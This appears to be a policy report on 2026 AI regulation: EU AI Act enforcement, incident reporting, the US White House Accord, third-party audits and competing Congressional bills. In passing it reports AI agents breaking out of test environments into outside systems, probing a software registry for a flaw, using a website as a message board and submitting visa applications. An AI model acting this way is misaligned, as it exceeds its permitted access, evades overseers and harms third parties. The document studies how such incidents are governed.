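Developers have published many safety frameworks since 2023, but these are weak evidence that anything changed inside the companies. Incident reports are better evidence because companies usually prefer to keep incidents quiet. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, and Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of the summer's incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies made these disclosures in the days before the Commission gained the power to fine them.

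OpenAI was less forthcoming about smaller incidents. Independent researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, of 18 September, reports that the company had filed no official report on this incident or on another, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. The Next Web, however, cites the Commission as saying that OpenAI did file a report on the German site. OpenAI may have filed it late.

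The law leaves room for such choices because it does not define exactly how serious an incident must be to require reporting. The Code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but it sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In September OpenAI introduced an internal system to report incidents faster. The Act, the bad press and criticism from OpenAI's own employees may all have contributed to that decision.

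Copyright allows a clearer comparison of duties with and without enforcement. From August 2025 the Act required developers to publish a summary of their training data. A year later more than 30 companies had not done so or had not answered informal questions about copyright, and the Commission sent them formal requests. A legal duty without a credible penalty was evidently not enough for these companies. Their replies will show whether the new enforcement powers make a difference.

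### Paper compliance and the regulator's expertise

A developer could satisfy much of the Code on paper by naming a head of risk oversight and writing a long report on each model, without changing its practices. A similar dispute arose in California in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The case illustrates a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own promises, since the company chooses the wording. But such laws also have some value, because without a published framework the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's conduct.

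The Commission has several ways to check what developers' documents say. It can fine a company for misleading answers, and in August it opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Direct testing would be the strongest check. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. But *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives 2027 as the EU's target for having extra evaluation capacity in operation. Until then, the office depends heavily on what developers and outside evaluators tell it.

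Another concern is whether the AI Office has enough experts. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But 38 people cannot repeat the tests of companies that run hundreds of thousands of them. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

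Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would make its small size less of a handicap. A regulator also doesn't need to match a developer's research staff to notice that a company has hired no outside evaluators or left a test environment connected to the internet. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and appoint experts for a particular evaluation. Judging whether a new model could escape its operators' control is much harder, and the developer's staff will usually know more about that than anyone the Commission can hire.

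### Delayed products and American retaliation

Developers can respond to a demanding law by withholding products from the places where it applies. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a Llama model that handled images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". Its main complaint was about European data protection rules, which restricted training on users' posts, so the case is weak evidence of how developers respond to safety testing requirements. It does show that a large company will give up some European users when it dislikes the rules.

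A short delay for testing may be what a legislature wants. Longer absences harm security as well as convenience, since European banks and hospitals could not use the withheld model to find flaws in their own software. Virkkunen has said both that models with strong hacking skills must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them, and these aims can conflict. But a developer that leaves Europe gives the market to its competitors, and that market is large enough that no leading American developer has left because of the AI Act.

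The American government may be a greater obstacle to enforcement than the developers. After the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring the same response, and the Commission would have to decide whether punishing a breach of the AI Act was worth the risk of tariffs on unrelated European industries. The campaigners who wrote to the Commission before August thought the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. By early December that period was more than half over, and the Commission had not announced a fine on any AI developer under the Act.

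## The White House accord and the bills in Congress, July to December 2026

When the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, American developers still had no federal duty to test their models or let others test them. Executive Order 14409 had left both decisions to the companies. By early December, six companies had accepted deadlines for outside audits, and members of Congress had drafted bills that would make testing compulsory, but none of the bills had become law.

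### How the incidents changed the bargain

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached computer systems outside their test environments. Anthropic has reported four such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Earlier debates about AI safety had mostly been about possible future harm. Now the developers had intruded on organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test, and some of the models involved were still unreleased at the time. This made it harder for a company to argue that an unreleased model concerned no one else.

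The push for a federal law began before the incidents. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. They introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post in favour of the bill, calls this turnaround fast for Congress. News of OpenAI's incident broke the week the bill was introduced, according to *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times.

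The incidents seem to have had more effect on what the bills contain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. The November election also contributed to that change.

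Developers were asking for rules too. In September Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". His essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), also praised a suggestion to place independent monitors inside the companies. That month Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and safety advocates supported outside audits (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026). Anthropic went further and gave members of Congress its own draft bill.

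### What the six companies promised

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both sell AI models.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and "alignment" (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). This monitoring covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. Each company also promised to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee receive the reports.

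The promises apply during training as well as after release, so they cover experimental models that the EU's AI Act may miss. But *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the Accord at length, and the quoted text includes no explicit promise to protect model weights from theft or to let government officials test a model. Of the three kinds of security work, the Accord therefore deals mainly with evaluation, which private auditors would do.

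The Accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might still face a lawsuit under ordinary consumer law, but one that quietly hired a weak auditor probably would not.

### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and runs its working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

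At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, but that week the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The first case before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

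Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force and is building its system for reporting incidents. Developers are supposed to use it to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. These warnings would help officials protect other systems, but developers have to trust that the government won't use their reports against them. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because Michael wrote the memo that supported its designation as a supply-chain risk.

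On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed on dates for several steps. The table is based on CNA's report of the White House statement.

| Promise in the Accord | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing them | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
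| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it possible to see whether the companies have done anything, which the Accord did not. But an auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before the board committee met, and the company might not finish its minimum standards until the end of that month. The first board reviews can confirm that a company has a team, an auditor and a set of rules, but they will come too early to show whether the controls work.

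### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The Accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the firm. An auditor that reports a serious failure may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor.

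The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have reduced this conflict of interest without ending it. The bill tracker PolicyRisk describes annual audits by "independent verification organizations", which the Commerce Department would license under conflict-of-interest rules. The GAO would monitor whether there were enough verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports this model, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that technology moves faster than any law, and that competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes could keep up. Competition would improve audits if verifiers lost business or their licences after missing a danger, but it would make audits worse if developers picked the easiest verifier.

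Government testers would avoid that problem because developers would not choose them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that, with so few to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testing would need more money, though. The discussion draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current rate of funding.

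Auditors need access as much as independence. An auditor who sees only a released model and a safety report can't tell whether the company's controls worked during training. Auditors also need unreleased models, versions with some safeguards switched off, records of past tests, and permission to question staff. Anthropic found its first cases of unauthorised access in its own test records, and an auditor without those records would have had to rely on the company for the number of cases. The June draft would have given auditors full access to records, personnel and systems.

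Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. Anthropic accepted that rule at the White House but has proposed a stricter one for itself in its draft bill. Evaluators would have to inform the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

### The bills compared

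Senators made an early attempt at an AI safety bill but left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive one. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), negotiators wanted the bill to give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others), let the government block unsafe models and override state laws.

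There were three leading proposals in early December. Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes Anthropic's draft to show what one developer would accept.

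| Proposal | Who tests | When | Can the government block a model? | Main sanction | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external use | Yes, if unacceptably dangerous | Civil penalties and liability to third parties | Discussion draft, bipartisan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before release | Yes, release needs approval | Refusal of approval | Introduced by Schiff |
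| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Annual audits in the July version | Yes | Up to $10 million per violation per day in the July version | Revision without its Republican co-author |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | Regular reviews | Only through a federal judge | Court order halting the model | Private draft |

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest reach. A company would have to submit a model for testing before its own staff used it, so the bill would cover experiments and internal tools that a law about released products leaves out. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only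 after 18 months, as long as the time between the Pentagon's first $200 million agreement with OpenAI and the appearance of this draft.

Unlike the other two, MONITOR would bar a developer from releasing a model until it has approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up sales. Under FRONTIER, the developer could release the model unless officials intervened, so a slow regulator would leave the public exposed. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone, although no law required it to.

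FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, however, would have imposed a fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order and made wilful violations a crime. A developer with Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion takes in about $129 million a day, so the fine would have cost it roughly 8 per cent of its sales. After 141 days the total would have equalled the $1.41 billion calculated earlier for the maximum European fine.

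That version would also have given developers some protection. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes an expedited hearing at which the commerce secretary would have to justify an emergency order, followed by review in the federal courts. Under the bill, no other part of the federal government could have restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 because of a Commerce Department letter that gave no details of the danger. A required hearing and a burden of proof would have protected the company better.

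The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company whose computers an AI agent had entered could then seek compensation without waiting for a regulator to act, whether or not the developer had passed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms the backstop that would give other duties consequences, but warns that turning the principle into a workable legal standard is the hardest part.

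### Fear of a backlash, or a wish to shape the rules

Companies had reason to fear both courts and voters. The signatories accepted the Accord five weeks before the November election, after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Audits might reassure customers and help a company show a court that it had taken reasonable care. After the signing, Zuckerberg posted that the new controls "should give people more confidence" in each company's technology.

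Meta's behaviour fits this explanation well. It had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and in June it was the only leading developer still outside CAISI's testing arrangements. It joined the Accord after the run of incidents, which included one of its own. However, the Accord also required much less of Meta than European law does, so the company may have joined simply because the commitments were easier to accept.

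Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence that companies want to shape the rules. Anthropic published the framework behind it in June, before the summer's incidents became public. The bill would let the government seek a halt only when a model posed a near-term risk of a disaster on the scale covered by California's SB 53, meaning more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the halt, and other agencies could not suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on audits and incident reports. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused harm on the scale the bill requires. The government could still act on a risk of such harm.

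These terms would limit the officials who had punished Anthropic earlier in the year. Like SB 53, they would also hold Anthropic's largest competitors to duties similar to ones it already accepts. That would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but the proposal could still be sincere, since a company that believes its models are dangerous has good reason to want rules for its competitors too.

The wider industry has mainly sought a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. CCIA was not among the organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

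Fear best explains why companies that had resisted outside scrutiny began to accept it in the autumn, but the wish to shape the rules better explains the content of the laws they support. A developer that expects regulation anyway has good reason to propose a version it can accept, so both motives lead to the same request.

### The administration's case for voluntary terms

The Accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and keeping the public's trust. As the technology develops, the Accord says, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." On this view, companies should try out audits first, and Congress can then require the ones that prove useful. A law passed too early might force developers to keep spending money on tests that newer models had made worthless.

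Voluntary terms are also quicker to introduce and change than legislation. The companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing the Accord. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the end of March 2027, most of its requirements would begin in late September 2028. The administration can change a voluntary arrangement after a single meeting, whereas Congress would have to vote again to correct a statute. In March 2026 the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", partly to preserve the American lead in AI.

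In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff objects that the whole industry faces a collective action problem: a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. The December deadlines ease part of this problem because everyone can see whether a competitor has hired an auditor, but nobody outside the company can see how thorough the audit was. A developer that spends heavily on a demanding audit may therefore be competing with a company that bought a cheap one, and the Accord gives officials no way to penalise that competitor.

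The administration's conduct also weakens its claim to favour voluntary terms. It restricted Anthropic's models in June and two weeks later persuaded OpenAI to delay a release. Developers cooperate with the task force knowing that officials have other powers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a turn towards corporate "self-policing", but the Commerce Department kept all its export powers when Trump signed it.

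### What the election changes, and what a veto could stop

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues give margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends must start again in the new one. That includes the July FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee.

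The new majority improves the prospects for mandatory testing. Maria Cantwell, who could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for independent audits before developers release the most dangerous kinds of model. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. Party leaders have not decided which committees would handle AI, and some incoming chairs oppose a special panel because it would take over part of their work.

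The Democratic majority is too small to enact a law without Republican votes. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Democrats would need four Republicans to get one to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

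Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so he could well veto a bill that created a licensing system, compulsory government testing or a new federal liability rule. Vetoing these measures would be harder if Congress attached them to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were already trying to use this year's defence bill to tighten controls on chip exports.

A veto would not stop congressional investigations, because committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A subpoena can force a company to produce its test records, but not to run a better test or delay a release.

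States can also act without the president. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and neither the Accord nor any of the three leading federal bills would stop states from passing stricter laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies that wanted one national rulebook would now have to persuade a Democratic House to override state laws, and probably have to accept compulsory audits in return.
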